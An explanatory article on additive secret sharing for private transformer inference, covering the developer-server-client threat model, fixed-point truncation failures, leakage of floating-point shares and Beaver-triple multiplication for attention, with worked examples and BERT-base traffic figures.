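# Additive Secret Sharing Between a Model Developer and a Server for Private Transformer Attention

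## The three parties and the parts of attention

Private transformer inference is a family of cryptographic methods for running a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, without letting the companies that operate it read the prompt. Most versions also hide the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from the person who sends the prompt. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems from 2022 to 2026 and found 49 that protect both. One design divides the work between the company that built the model and the company that hosts it. Each holds an additive share of every activation, which is any value the network computes from the prompt. Each share looks random on its own, and the two add up to the real value.

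A hospital makes a good example. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Nimbus*, describe one that wants to use another organisation's model to improve its diagnoses. Without cryptography, either the hospital uploads patient data or the organisation hands over a proprietary model. Suppose also that the organisation owns no large data centre and rents space in somebody else's. There are now three parties:

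- The hospital is the client. It owns the prompt, receives the answer, and wants both hidden from the other two.
- The organisation that trained the model is the model developer. It wants its weights hidden from the hospital and also from the firm that hosts them.
- The hosting firm is the server. It brings the graphics processors and has no secret of its own to protect.

Das and colleagues note that "model privacy" in this field refers to the weights, while the architecture, the matrix dimensions and the length of the prompt usually remain visible. The server may well know, for example, that the hospital sent 128 tokens to a 12-layer model. The client also learns a little about the weights from the answer, which no protocol of this kind can prevent because the client has to receive the answer.

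### One attention head, with sizes

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. These vectors are the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the width of the model. Each layer takes a matrix of this size and returns another of the same size. Within a layer, self-attention combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

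Attention runs in $H$ parallel heads, each of width $d_h = d/H$. The usual test case is BERT-base, a language-understanding model from Google with 110 million parameters. *BOLT*, by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, runs it with $n = 128$, $d = 768$ and $H = 12$, so $d_h = 64$.

A head starts with three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of size $d \times d_h$. They turn $X$ into queries, keys and values:

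$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

All three results have size $n \times d_h$. (Real models often add a bias vector here, which changes nothing below.) The head then compares every query with every key:

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M$$

$S$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of scores, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$. $M$ is the mask. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, $M$ has zeros on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it, so that no token can draw on a later one. BERT is an encoder and has no such triangle, so every token can draw on every other. Pang and colleagues write the divisor as $\sqrt{d}$, with $d$ as the full width, which can confuse readers comparing papers. BERT divides by the square root of the head dimension, which is 8, not about 28.

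Softmax comes next. It works on each row of $S$ separately and turns it into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{S_{ik}}}$$

The head multiplies the attention weights $A$ by the values $V$ to get $AV$, of size $n \times d_h$. The layer concatenates the results of all $H$ heads, which restores the full width $d$, and multiplies the result by the output projection $W_O$, of size $d \times d$.

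Two more functions complete the layer. LayerNorm takes one token's vector $x$, subtracts its mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescales with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

GELU acts on single numbers in the feed-forward network, where erf is the Gauss error function:

$$\text{GELU}(x) = \frac{x}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

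For a protocol on shares, what matters about each step is how the prompt enters it.

| Step | Size of the result in BERT-base | How the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|
| $XW_Q$, $XW_K$, $XW_V$ | 128 × 64 each, per head | linear |
| $QK^\top$ | 128 × 128 per head | product of two prompt-dependent matrices |
| Division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, adding $M$ | 128 × 128 per head | linear, plus a constant |
| Softmax | 128 × 128 per head | nonlinear |
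| $AV$ | 128 × 64 per head | product of two prompt-dependent matrices |
| Output projection $W_O$ | 128 × 768 | linear |
| Adding back the layer's input | 128 × 768 | linear |
| LayerNorm | 128 × 768 | nonlinear |
| First feed-forward matrix | 128 × 3072 | linear |
| GELU | 128 × 3072 | nonlinear |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 128 × 768 | linear |

A second addition and LayerNorm follow the feed-forward network.

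The linear steps are the easiest. If $X = X_0 + X_1$, then $XW = X_0W + X_1W$, so two parties that both have $W$ can each multiply their own share without seeing the other's. The scores are harder because $X$ appears twice in $QK^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$, so splitting $X$ produces cross terms that combine the two parties' shares. The parties have to exchange messages to compute those terms. The nonlinear steps are harder still because the parties can't apply the function to their shares separately and add the results. For example, $e^{a+b}$ is not $e^a + e^b$. These steps also apply to many numbers. By the sizes in the table, one pass through BERT-base's 12 layers applies GELU to about 4.7 million of them.

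"Linear" in the table means linear in the prompt, assuming both computing parties can use the weights. If the weights are secret and split into shares, $XW$ becomes a product of two secrets. Das and colleagues find that multiplications by weights add comparatively little overhead, though more when the weights are shared. The two products inside attention add more, and the nonlinear steps dominate. Centaur, the central protocol in this subject, avoids the problem of secret weights by giving the server the weights in a secretly scrambled order.

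### Two arrangements with the same name

Papers use "two-party" for the pair that does the computing, and which pair that is has changed.

In the older arrangement, used by Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee, the client and the model's owner compute together. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which one party holds the private input and the other holds the model. The client's machine, here the hospital's, keeps one share of each activation, the owner's machine keeps the other, and the two exchange messages layer after layer until they produce the answer. *EncFormer* (2026) still presents client and server as the standard two-party setting. In these papers, "server" means a company that both owns and runs the model.

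*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the newer arrangement, in which the developer and the server compute together. The client splits its prompt into two shares, sends one to each of them, and at the end adds the two shares of the answer it receives. It takes no part in computing the layers in between. The client is also the dealer, which means it prepares the multiplication triples, random matrices that the developer and the server use up when they multiply shared matrices. Luo and colleagues call their setting three-party, although only the developer and the server carry out the shared computation.

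Other protocols assign the roles differently. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in which the user deals the triples to several servers, and others that add a separate trusted dealer. Client-and-owner designs remain the most common. Das and colleagues labelled 27 of the 62 systems they audited as two-party, 16 as client-server, 6 as having several servers and 6 as having an outside helper.

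The parties are numbered differently from paper to paper, so only roles identify them reliably. Luo and colleagues call the developer party 0, the server party 1 and the client party 2. In *EncFormer*, party 0 is the client. In BOLT, party 1 is the company with the model and party 2 is the client.

### Why split the developer from the server

Part of the reason is that a client holding one share has to do about as much work as the company on the other side. Li and colleagues observe in the Nimbus paper that existing two-party frameworks are designed for a client with resources similar to the server's, for example 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. These requirements rule out a phone, though a hospital might meet them.

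The network connection is a tighter limit. Lu and colleagues compared the traffic for a single BERT-base inference on 128 tokens and found 76.5 GB for Iron, 59.6 GB for BOLT and 6.4 GB for BumbleBee. At 100 megabits per second, even BumbleBee's traffic takes about eight and a half minutes to transfer, and Iron's takes an hour and forty minutes. The figures vary a good deal between implementations (Pang and colleagues measured 281 GB for their version of Iron), but none of them suits a home or mobile connection. If the developer and the server do the computing, the heavy traffic runs between two companies that can pay for a fast link.

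The other part of the case is that the developer of a model is often not the firm that serves it, so the usual picture of one "model owner" is wrong. Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) argued this in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, based on two services of their own. *STIP*, the later version by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues that appeared at a security conference in February 2026, identifies the services. One is a campus-security chatbot at the University of Science and Technology of China, with a few hundred users, and the other is an in-car assistant built with the carmaker NIO, which has to serve hundreds of thousands. The developers had enough hardware to fine-tune open models but not to run a large service for years, so they turned to public clouds. The researchers also pointed to OpenAI, which has served ChatGPT from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

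Yuan and colleagues treat Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a third case. Apple develops the model, and the cluster that runs it is built so that even Apple's administrators cannot read what users send. They say this amounts in theory to a developer and a server that do not collude, though it depends on Apple's chips and a hardened operating system. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that the arrangement fits badly when a company like Google develops its own models and hosts them on its own cloud, because there is no second firm to hold the other share.

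Luo and colleagues cite this argument as the basis for their own three-party setting, but I think it supports STIP better.

In STIP, the developer scrambles the weights once, uploads them, and leaves the serving to the cloud. In Centaur, the developer holds a share of every activation, so it must stay online for every query and multiply its share by the same large weight matrices as the server. A developer might rent a cloud because its own machines cannot serve hundreds of thousands of users, but it would still need machines for this work. Centaur assumes that both companies have ample resources.

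### Semi-honest behaviour and non-collusion

Two assumptions stand behind nearly all of these protocols, and they cover different things.

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. A semi-honest server may store every share it receives, compare thousands of queries and run any analysis it likes afterwards, but it does not send false values, swap in different weights or pose as a client. Lu and colleagues add the usual limits that the adversary controls only one party, chosen at the start, and has bounded computing power. Pang and colleagues assume semi-honest parties because the client already has to trust the provider to some extent to perform the service, and because protocols that make this assumption are much more practical. Of the 62 designs that Das and colleagues counted, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only 4 defend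 against parties that break the protocol.

Non-collusion means that particular parties do not pool what they have seen. Two semi-honest parties can follow every step of the protocol and still share this information. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the developer and the server do not collude to read the client's prompt, and that the server and the client do not collude to get the developer's weights. They do not need to rule out collusion between the developer and the client, because those two already own all the private data between them.

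The older arrangement requires less trust from the client. If a hospital keeps one share on its own machine, nobody can reconstruct an activation without that share, so the hospital doesn't have to worry about the model's owner colluding with anyone. In the newer arrangement, the hospital gives both shares away, and its prompt stays secret only if two companies that already do business with each other don't combine them.

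Yuan and colleagues expect the developer and the server not to collude because the weights are proprietary and the developer does not trust the server with them. That is a good reason for the developer to withhold its weights, but a much weaker reason for the server to withhold its share of a prompt from the developer, who could then read the prompt without revealing any weights. Contracts, privacy law and the server's reputation have to deter the server from passing on its share. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the developer and the server do share their secrets, the client's input may be exposed, and the stronger two-party protocols may then be necessary.

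## How an activation is split into two shares

A hospital that sends its prompt to two companies needs each company to learn nothing from its own share. This depends on how the client's software makes the shares. The software works with the whole numbers from 0 to $2^{64}-1$, and any result outside this range wraps around, as hours do on a clock. A 64-bit processor does this anyway when a sum overflows. To share a number $x$, the client draws a random number $r$, with every number in the range equally likely, and computes:

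$$x_0 = r, \qquad x_1 = x - r \bmod 2^{64}$$

The client sends $x_0$ to the developer and $x_1$ to the server. The two shares add up to $x$ modulo $2^{64}$. To share a matrix, the client draws a new $r$ for every entry. If it used the same $r$ for two entries, the server could subtract one entry's share from the other's and learn the difference between the two secrets.

### Why a single share reveals nothing

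The developer's share is $r$ itself, which the client draws without regard to $x$. The server's share is calculated from $x$, but it is just as random. Take any number $s$ in the range. The server receives $s$ only if $r$ equals $x - s$, and exactly one of the $2^{64}$ possible values of $r$ does:

$$P[x_1 = s] = P[r = x - s \bmod 2^{64}] = \frac{1}{2^{64}}$$

The server's share is equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the secret $x$ is, so even unlimited computing power would not help the server guess $x$. Most encryption gives a weaker guarantee because it relies on a mathematical problem that would take too long to solve.

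*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example modulo 256, where −5 wraps around to 251. Suppose one party holds the share 201. If the other party holds 60, the secret is 5, and if the other party holds 50, the secret is −5, so the party with 201 can't even tell whether the secret is positive.

In practice, the guarantee is slightly weaker because software usually gets $r$ from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach in the Facebook AI Research framework of the same name, which Luo and colleagues used to build Centaur. Anyone who could break the generator could predict $r$ and remove it. The proof also covers only a share on its own, so if the parties later reveal a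 value to each other, that step needs a separate security argument.

Two other kinds of secret sharing are common in this field. Shamir's threshold scheme hides the secret in a random polynomial over a prime field and gives each party one point on it, so that any large enough group of parties can reconstruct the secret. Three-party replicated sharing splits the secret into three additive shares and gives each party two of them, so that any two parties can reconstruct it.

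### Operations that need no messages

Suppose the developer and the server hold shares of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Each party can add its share of $X$ to its share of $Y$, and the results are shares of $X + Y$. A transformer uses this whenever it adds a layer's input back to its output.

The developer and the server can also add a constant they both know, such as a public bias, but only one of them should add it to its share. If both did, the constant would count twice.

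The most useful free operation is multiplication by a matrix $W$ that both parties know, where each party simply multiplies its own share. Here is an example modulo 256. The secret is the row vector $x = (7, -3)$, which the client stores as (7, 253). It draws the random numbers 201 and 90 for the developer, which leaves 62 and 163 for the server. The public matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

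and the correct answer is $xW = (5, 10)$.

| | Developer | Server | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of $x$ | (201, 90) | (62, 163) | (7, 253) |
| Shares of $xW$ | (160, 111) | (101, 155) | (5, 10) |
| After the developer adds (4, 0) | (164, 111) | (101, 155) | (9, 10) |

For instance, the developer gets its 160 from $201 \times 2 + 90 \times 3 = 672$, which wraps around twice to 160. The parties exchange no messages in any row. In Centaur, the large projections also need no messages, but $QK^\top$ and $AV$ do.

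### Real numbers as integers

Activations are real numbers, mostly small fractions. Computers normally store such numbers in floating point, with some bits for the digits and some for the position of the point. Floating point works badly on shares because the parties would have to line up the points before every addition without knowing where they are. *SoK* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a survey of rescaling methods, reports that the best protocol for a single floating-point addition takes 49 rounds of messages.

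Most protocols therefore use fixed-point encoding, in which the point never moves. The client multiplies each number by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, and rounds to the nearest integer:

$$\bar{a} = \text{round}(a \cdot 2^{16}) \bmod 2^{64}$$

For example, 1.5 becomes 98,304. Negative numbers wrap around from the top of the range, so −1.5 becomes $2^{64} - 98{,}304$. The lower half of the range represents zero and positive numbers, and the upper half represents negative numbers.

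The 16 fractional bits are CrypTen's default, which Luo and colleagues keep for Centaur. Kei and Chow (2025) use the same setting in *SHAFT*, another two-party system for transformers. This setting can represent positive or negative numbers up to about 140 trillion in size, in steps of about 0.000015. A neural network's activations stay far below a trillion, but the parties need most of the spare room for multiplication.

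The product of two encoded numbers contains the factor $2^{16}$ twice. If the parties multiply 1.5 by itself, they get $98{,}304^2 = 9{,}663{,}676{,}416$, which is $2.25 \times 2^{32}$. They must divide this by $2^{16}$ to get 147,456, the normal encoding of 2.25. Multiplying by a public weight requires the same division, since public weights are also fractions in fixed-point encoding.

Without this rescaling, the numbers would soon exceed the range. The output of an attention head is a product of four matrices: the input $X$, the value weights $W_V$, the attention weights $A$ and the output projection $W_O$. Their scaling factors would multiply to $2^{64}$, which is zero modulo $2^{64}$, so the whole-number part of the result would be lost. For a matrix product, the parties can add up all the terms of an entry and rescale the sum once.

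### Rescaling each share separately

Dividing by $2^{16}$ drops the last 16 bits, so this step is called truncation. The usual two-party method comes from SecureML, a 2017 system for machine learning on shares, and requires no messages between the parties. The server drops the last 16 bits of its share. The developer negates its share, drops the last 16 bits and negates the result.

The answer is usually off by at most one in its last digit, because each party discards its own remainder and neither knows whether the remainders would have produced a carry. With 16 fractional bits, this error is about 0.000015, which is harmless. Occasionally, though, the answer is completely wrong. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows both errors with the secret 75, working modulo 256 and dropping four bits. The right answer is 75 divided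 by 16, rounded down, which is 4.

- If the server holds 245 and the developer holds 86, the server gets 15. The developer negates 86 to 170, drops four bits to get 10, and negates that to −10. The sum is 5, which is off by one.
- If the server holds 43 and the developer holds 32, the server gets 2. The developer negates 32 to 224, drops four bits to get 14, and negates that to −14. The sum is −12, which is off by 16.

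If $R$ is the developer's negated share, the server's share is $x + R$, modulo the size of the range. In the example where the answer is 5, $75 + 170 = 245$ stays below 256, and the method works. In the example where the answer is −12, $75 + 224 = 299$ wraps around to 43. The server then divides a number that is 256 too small, so its result is 16 too small, and no later step corrects the error.

With 64 bits and a positive $x$, the sum $x + R$ wraps around for exactly $x$ of the $2^{64}$ possible values of $R$. If the true value of the product is $a$, the integer before rescaling is $a \cdot 2^{32}$. By symmetry the same count holds for negative numbers, so the probability of failure is:

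$$P[\text{failure}] = \frac{|a| \cdot 2^{32}}{2^{64}} = |a| \cdot 2^{-32}$$

This agrees with Knott and colleagues' two-party formula. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for fine-tuning language models on shares, uses $|a| \cdot 2^{-31}$, which is twice as large and follows a more cautious bound from SecureML. A failure puts the decoded result off by $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion.

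### How often a layer fails

Kei and Chow limit attention scores to between −4 and 12 before softmax because most scores are small. A score of 4 is therefore realistic. The chance that rescaling ruins it is $4 \times 2^{-32}$, or about one in a billion.

A layer rescales a great many numbers, however. In BERT-base with 128 tokens, the matrix products of one layer have about 1.18 million entries in total. If their average size is also 4, the expected number of failures per layer is:

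$$\frac{1{,}180{,}000 \times 4}{2^{32}} \approx 0.0011$$

This is one failure in about 900 layers, so with BERT-base's 12 layers, roughly one inference in 76 would contain a failure. If the average size is 1, the rate would be about one inference in 300. Protocols that also compute softmax, GELU and LayerNorm on shares should fail more often, because they rescale many more numbers, some of them much larger.

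One failure can also cause others. If a hidden state contains a false value of 4.3 billion and the next weight is 0.05, their product is about 215 million. By the same formula, rescaling that product fails about 5% of the time, and the false value enters hundreds of such products.

Measurements by Xie and colleagues suggest that these estimates are about right. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on batches of 32 examples, with eight of its layers computed on shares. About 10% of training steps contained a failure when the texts averaged 17 tokens, and half did when they averaged 100. The second figure is equivalent to about 2% per example, although a training step includes a backward pass that inference does not need. Failures also do more harm in training, because the optimiser stores the error and applies it to later steps, whereas a failure in inference affects only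 the answer in progress. On one task with two possible answers, accuracy was 52.7% with the corrupted steps and 65.7% when the protocol skipped them.

Each extra fractional bit halves the rounding error but quadruples the chance of failure, because the product carries the scaling factor twice. Piranha, a framework for private machine learning on graphics processors, recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit range, and its published accuracy showed no problem. Zhou and colleagues found that its code used a fixed number where the protocol requires a random one, which hid the failures. With real random numbers, the two-party accuracy of VGG16, an image classifier, fell from 88.31% to 10.60% on a ten-class test, about the same as guessing. Piranha rescales by a different method, but its failure probability is of the same kind. At 26 bits the formula gives $|a|/4096$, or about one failure in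 a thousand for a value of 4. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues put the usual choice at 12 to 16 bits.

The parties can avoid large errors with an exact truncation protocol, but they then have to exchange messages after every product. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues report that exact methods typically work on the individual bits of the shares, and that the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the bit length. During inference, failures in local truncation spoil about one answer in a hundred at worst, by the estimate above. Local truncation therefore seems reasonable for a chatbot but doubtful for a hospital, unless the hospital runs important queries twice.

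Cryptographers have also disagreed about whether local truncation is secure. The parties send nothing during the step, so neither learns anything directly from it. But the last digit of the result depends on the same random number that hid the input, and one group argued that standard definitions of security do not allow this. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues report that another group later proved the existing schemes secure under a different description of what truncation should do.

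### Sharing floating-point numbers

Graphics processors are poor at the integer arithmetic that this scheme requires. Pentyala and colleagues point out that the processors' fastest circuits multiply floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers. CrypTen works around this by splitting each 64-bit integer into four pieces and replacing each multiplication with a sum of ten products of pieces. *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead shares floating-point numbers directly. The client and the model's owner compute together in its protocol, which also uses secret permutations.

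The secrecy proof fails when $r$ is a real number, because it needs a uniform $r$ and no uniform distribution exists over the real numbers. Such a distribution would give every interval of length one the same probability. There are infinitely many of these intervals, so their probabilities would add up to zero or infinity, not one. Any actual distribution of $r$ is more concentrated in some places than in others, and $x$ shifts the distribution of $x - r$. A party that sees $x - r$ therefore learns a little about $x$.

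PermLLM limits this leak by making the noise much larger than the secret. Its mean square is $K^2$ times that of the secret, with $K = 100$. Zheng and colleagues prove that multiplication preserves this ratio. If it holds for the shares of $x$ and $y$, then it holds for each party's share $z_i$ of the product $z = xy$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(z_i - z)^2] \geq K^2\, \mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

The proof works because the difference between a share and the product always contains a fresh random number from the multiplication triple. This number is independent of the other terms, and its mean square is already $K^2$ times that of the product.

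This theorem bounds the average size of the noise but not what a party can infer. Suppose the noise were zero 99% of the time and 1,000 times the size of the secret otherwise. Nobody would choose such noise, but its mean square would satisfy the bound with $K = 100$, even though the share would usually equal the secret.

If the noise is Gaussian, a single number leaks very little. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an entry is $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of an activation. If the noise has standard deviation $100\sigma$, the observer's best guess is right 50.4% of the time.

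But a hidden state has thousands of entries, and the small leaks add up. During multiplication in PermLLM, both parties see the activation minus its noise, and the model's owner can run any candidate prompt through its own model for comparison. Suppose it wants to decide which of two candidates produced the hidden states it sees. If the candidates' entries are unrelated and the noise is independent, the best test is right with probability

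$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2m}}{2K}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of entries and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For one token in a model of width 4,096, this is 67%. For ten tokens it is 92%. Choosing between two candidates is much easier than finding an unknown prompt, but a share modulo $2^{64}$ would leave the owner at exactly 50%. Zheng and colleagues point out that PermLLM never shares the same value twice, so nobody can average the noise away over repeated shares. That does not prevent an observer from combining different entries.

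More noise would reduce the leak, but floating-point numbers have little room for it. *Differentially Private Selection from Secure Distributed Computing* (2023) shows that in a similar case, ordinary integers that do not wrap around, random shares $\kappa$ bits longer than the secret leak at most about $2^{-\kappa}$. Ugurbil, de Vega and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Report on Secure Truncation with Applications to LLM Quantization*, put the customary margin at around 40 bits. PermLLM's factor of 100 gives less than seven bits. Its 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only 24 significant bits, so 40 bits of noise would round the activation away. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their floating-point shares are not perfectly secret, and note that PermLLM can use integer shares instead, which would remove this leak but make the arithmetic slower.

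## Multiplying two shared matrices

The developer and the server still have to exchange messages to compute two products in attention, the scores $QK^\top$ and the product $PV$, where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights. We write $P$ rather than $A$ because cryptographers use $A$ for a random matrix in this setting.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two secret matrices. The developer holds $X_0$ and $Y_0$, and the server holds $X_1$ and $Y_1$. Since each matrix is the sum of its two shares, the product has four terms:

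$$XY = \underbrace{X_0Y_0}_{\text{developer}} + \underbrace{X_1Y_1}_{\text{server}} + \underbrace{X_0Y_1 + X_1Y_0}_{\text{both}}$$

The developer can compute $X_0Y_0$ and the server can compute $X_1Y_1$. The other two terms, called cross terms, each need one matrix from the developer and one from the server. If the developer sent $Y_0$ to the server, the server would have both shares of $Y$ and could read it.

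### Beaver's method

*Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992) proposed doing each multiplication on random numbers in advance and correcting the result once the real inputs arrive. The original protocol was for many parties with Shamir shares. The version for two parties with additive shares is quite short.

Before the prompt arrives, a dealer draws a random matrix $A$ of the same size as $X$ and a random matrix $B$ of the same size as $Y$. It computes $C = AB$ and splits all three into shares. These matrices are the multiplication triple, and neither company knows any of them. When the companies need $XY$, they take three steps:

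1. The developer sends $X_0 - A_0$ and $Y_0 - B_0$ to the server, while the server sends $X_1 - A_1$ and $Y_1 - B_1$ to the developer.
2. Each company adds what it sent to what it received. Both now know $E = X - A$ and $F = Y - B$.
3. Each company computes its share of the product:

$$Z_0 = EF + EB_0 + A_0F + C_0, \qquad Z_1 = EB_1 + A_1F + C_1$$

To check the algebra, add the two shares and replace $C$ with $AB$:

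$$Z_0 + Z_1 = EF + EB + AF + AB = (E + A)(F + B) = XY$$

Only the developer includes $EF$ in its share, as with any constant that both companies know. The order of the factors matters, since $EB$ and $BE$ are different matrices. The identity holds modulo $2^{64}$, so wraparound doesn't cause errors. Each company then rescales its own share, as it does after any fixed-point multiplication.

Here is an example modulo 10, where only the last digit of each number counts. The product of the two secret matrices is:

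$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix} \equiv \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

| | Developer | Server | Sum modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of $X$ | $\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}3&8\\8&3\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Shares of $Y$ | $\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\9&5\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}6&7\\2&8\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ |
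| Shares of $A$ | $\begin{pmatrix}3&9\\6&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\6&9\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}7&5\\2&9\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Shares of $B$ | $\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&7\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}9&7\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&8\\6&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Shares of $C = AB$ | $\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\8&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&8\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}8&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$ |
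| Messages that give $E$ | $\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\9&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}9&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&7\\1&5\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Messages that give $F$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}7&0\\8&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\5&2\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Shares of $XY$ | $\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ |

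For instance, the developer's top-left entry is 6, the last digit of 7 + 4 + 9 + 6 = 26. These four numbers are the top-left entries of $EF$, $EB_0$, $A_0F$ and $C_0$.

### Why the openings disclose nothing

Both companies see $E$ and $F$ in full. Each entry of $E$ is an entry of $X$ minus a random number that neither company knows, so it reveals no more than a single share does. Beaver points out that this is true for any inputs.

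A full proof has to cover everything a company sees together, because messages that are harmless individually could reveal something in combination. Cryptographers prove this with a simulator, an algorithm that gets only the company's own inputs and output and must generate messages with exactly the same probability distribution as the ones the company receives. If a simulator exists, the company can't learn anything from the real messages beyond what its own inputs and output reveal, because it could have run the simulator itself.

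Take the developer first. Its inputs are $X_0$ and $Y_0$, and its output is $Z_0$. The simulator works as follows:

1. It draws $A_0$ and $B_0$ at random, along with two random matrices in place of the server's messages.
2. It adds $X_0 - A_0$ and $Y_0 - B_0$ to those messages to get $E$ and $F$.
3. It sets $C_0 = Z_0 - EF - EB_0 - A_0F$, so that the developer's formula gives the right output.

In the real protocol, $A_0$, $B_0$ and $C_0$ are independent and uniformly random. The server's messages are also uniformly random, because they contain $A_1$ and $B_1$, which the developer knows nothing about. In the simulation, the first four matrices are random by construction, and $C_0$ is random because $Z_0$ is. The two distributions are therefore identical, and the simulator never uses $X$, $Y$ or the server's shares. The proof for the server is the same, except that the server's formula has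 no $EF$ term.

The argument assumes that the dealer gives neither company any information about the other's shares of the triple, and that all parties follow the protocol.

### Masked opening and reconstruction

Revealing $E$ is a masked opening. It affects privacy very differently from reconstructing an activation, even though a company adds two shares together in both cases.

Suppose one of the scores is 4. In a masked opening, both companies see 4 minus a random number, so they learn nothing about the score. Reconstruction reveals the 4 itself to one company. If the companies permute the scores first, that company doesn't know which position the 4 came from, but it still knows that one of the scores is 4.

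In every layer, Centaur multiplies shared matrices using masked openings, and the server then reconstructs permuted activations for the nonlinear steps. Luo and colleagues give a simulation proof of security for the operations on shares, but rely on a statistical argument and experiments with known attacks for the permuted values.

### Using a triple twice

The proof also requires a new triple for every multiplication. Suppose the companies use the same $A$ for two secret matrices $X$ and $X'$. Both of them see $E = X - A$ and $E' = X' - A$, and subtraction removes the mask:

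$$E' - E = X' - X$$

In the example above, let $X'$ be the same as $X$ except that its last entry is 9 instead of 4. With the same $A$, the second opening is $\begin{pmatrix}4&7\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. Both companies can see that three entries are unchanged and the fourth has gone up by 5.

This would be serious in a transformer. In BERT's first layer, each row of $Q$ depends on only one token and its position. If two prompts have the same token in the same place, that row of $E' - E$ is zero, apart from rounding errors in the last digit. The companies could therefore see where two patients' records have the same wording. If the developer knew one of the prompts, it could also run that prompt through its own model to get $X$ and then calculate $X'$.

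Beaver called his list of random products a "one-time table", after the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secure as long as nobody uses the same key twice.

Reusing a mask is safe only when the matrix it hides stays the same. *CryptGNN* (2025), a protocol for neural networks that process graphs, uses the same $B$ for every request because $B$ masks a fixed set of weights. $F$ is then the same every time, so the companies learn nothing new from it and need to open it only once. They still need a new $A$ and $C$ for each request. In attention, all the factors change with the prompt, so reuse doesn't help between prompts. It could help while a model generates text, because the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same between steps. The companies could keep the masked versions and open only the new rows.

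### Traffic of the two attention products

The factors of an attention product are usually not square. *Learning-Augmented Perfectly Secure Collaborative Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives the general rule for the triple: if $X$ has size $a \times b$ and $Y$ has size $b \times c$, then $A$ and $B$ have the same sizes as $X$ and $Y$, and $C$ has size $a \times c$. Each company sends $ab + bc$ numbers of 64 bits, so the total in both directions is:

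$$2 \times 64 \times (ab + bc) = 128\,b(a + c) \text{ bits}$$

For square matrices, $a = b = c = n$, which gives $256n^2$ bits, the same figure Luo and colleagues give for Centaur. They also count one round, because each company can send its message without waiting for the other's.

For BERT-base with 128 tokens, the two products need this much traffic:

| Product | First factor | Second factor | Per head | Per layer, 12 heads |
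|---|---|---|---|---|
| $QK^\top$ | 128 × 64 | 64 × 128 | 256 KiB | 3 MiB |
| $PV$ | 128 × 128 | 128 × 64 | 384 KiB | 4.5 MiB |
| Both | | | 640 KiB | 7.5 MiB |

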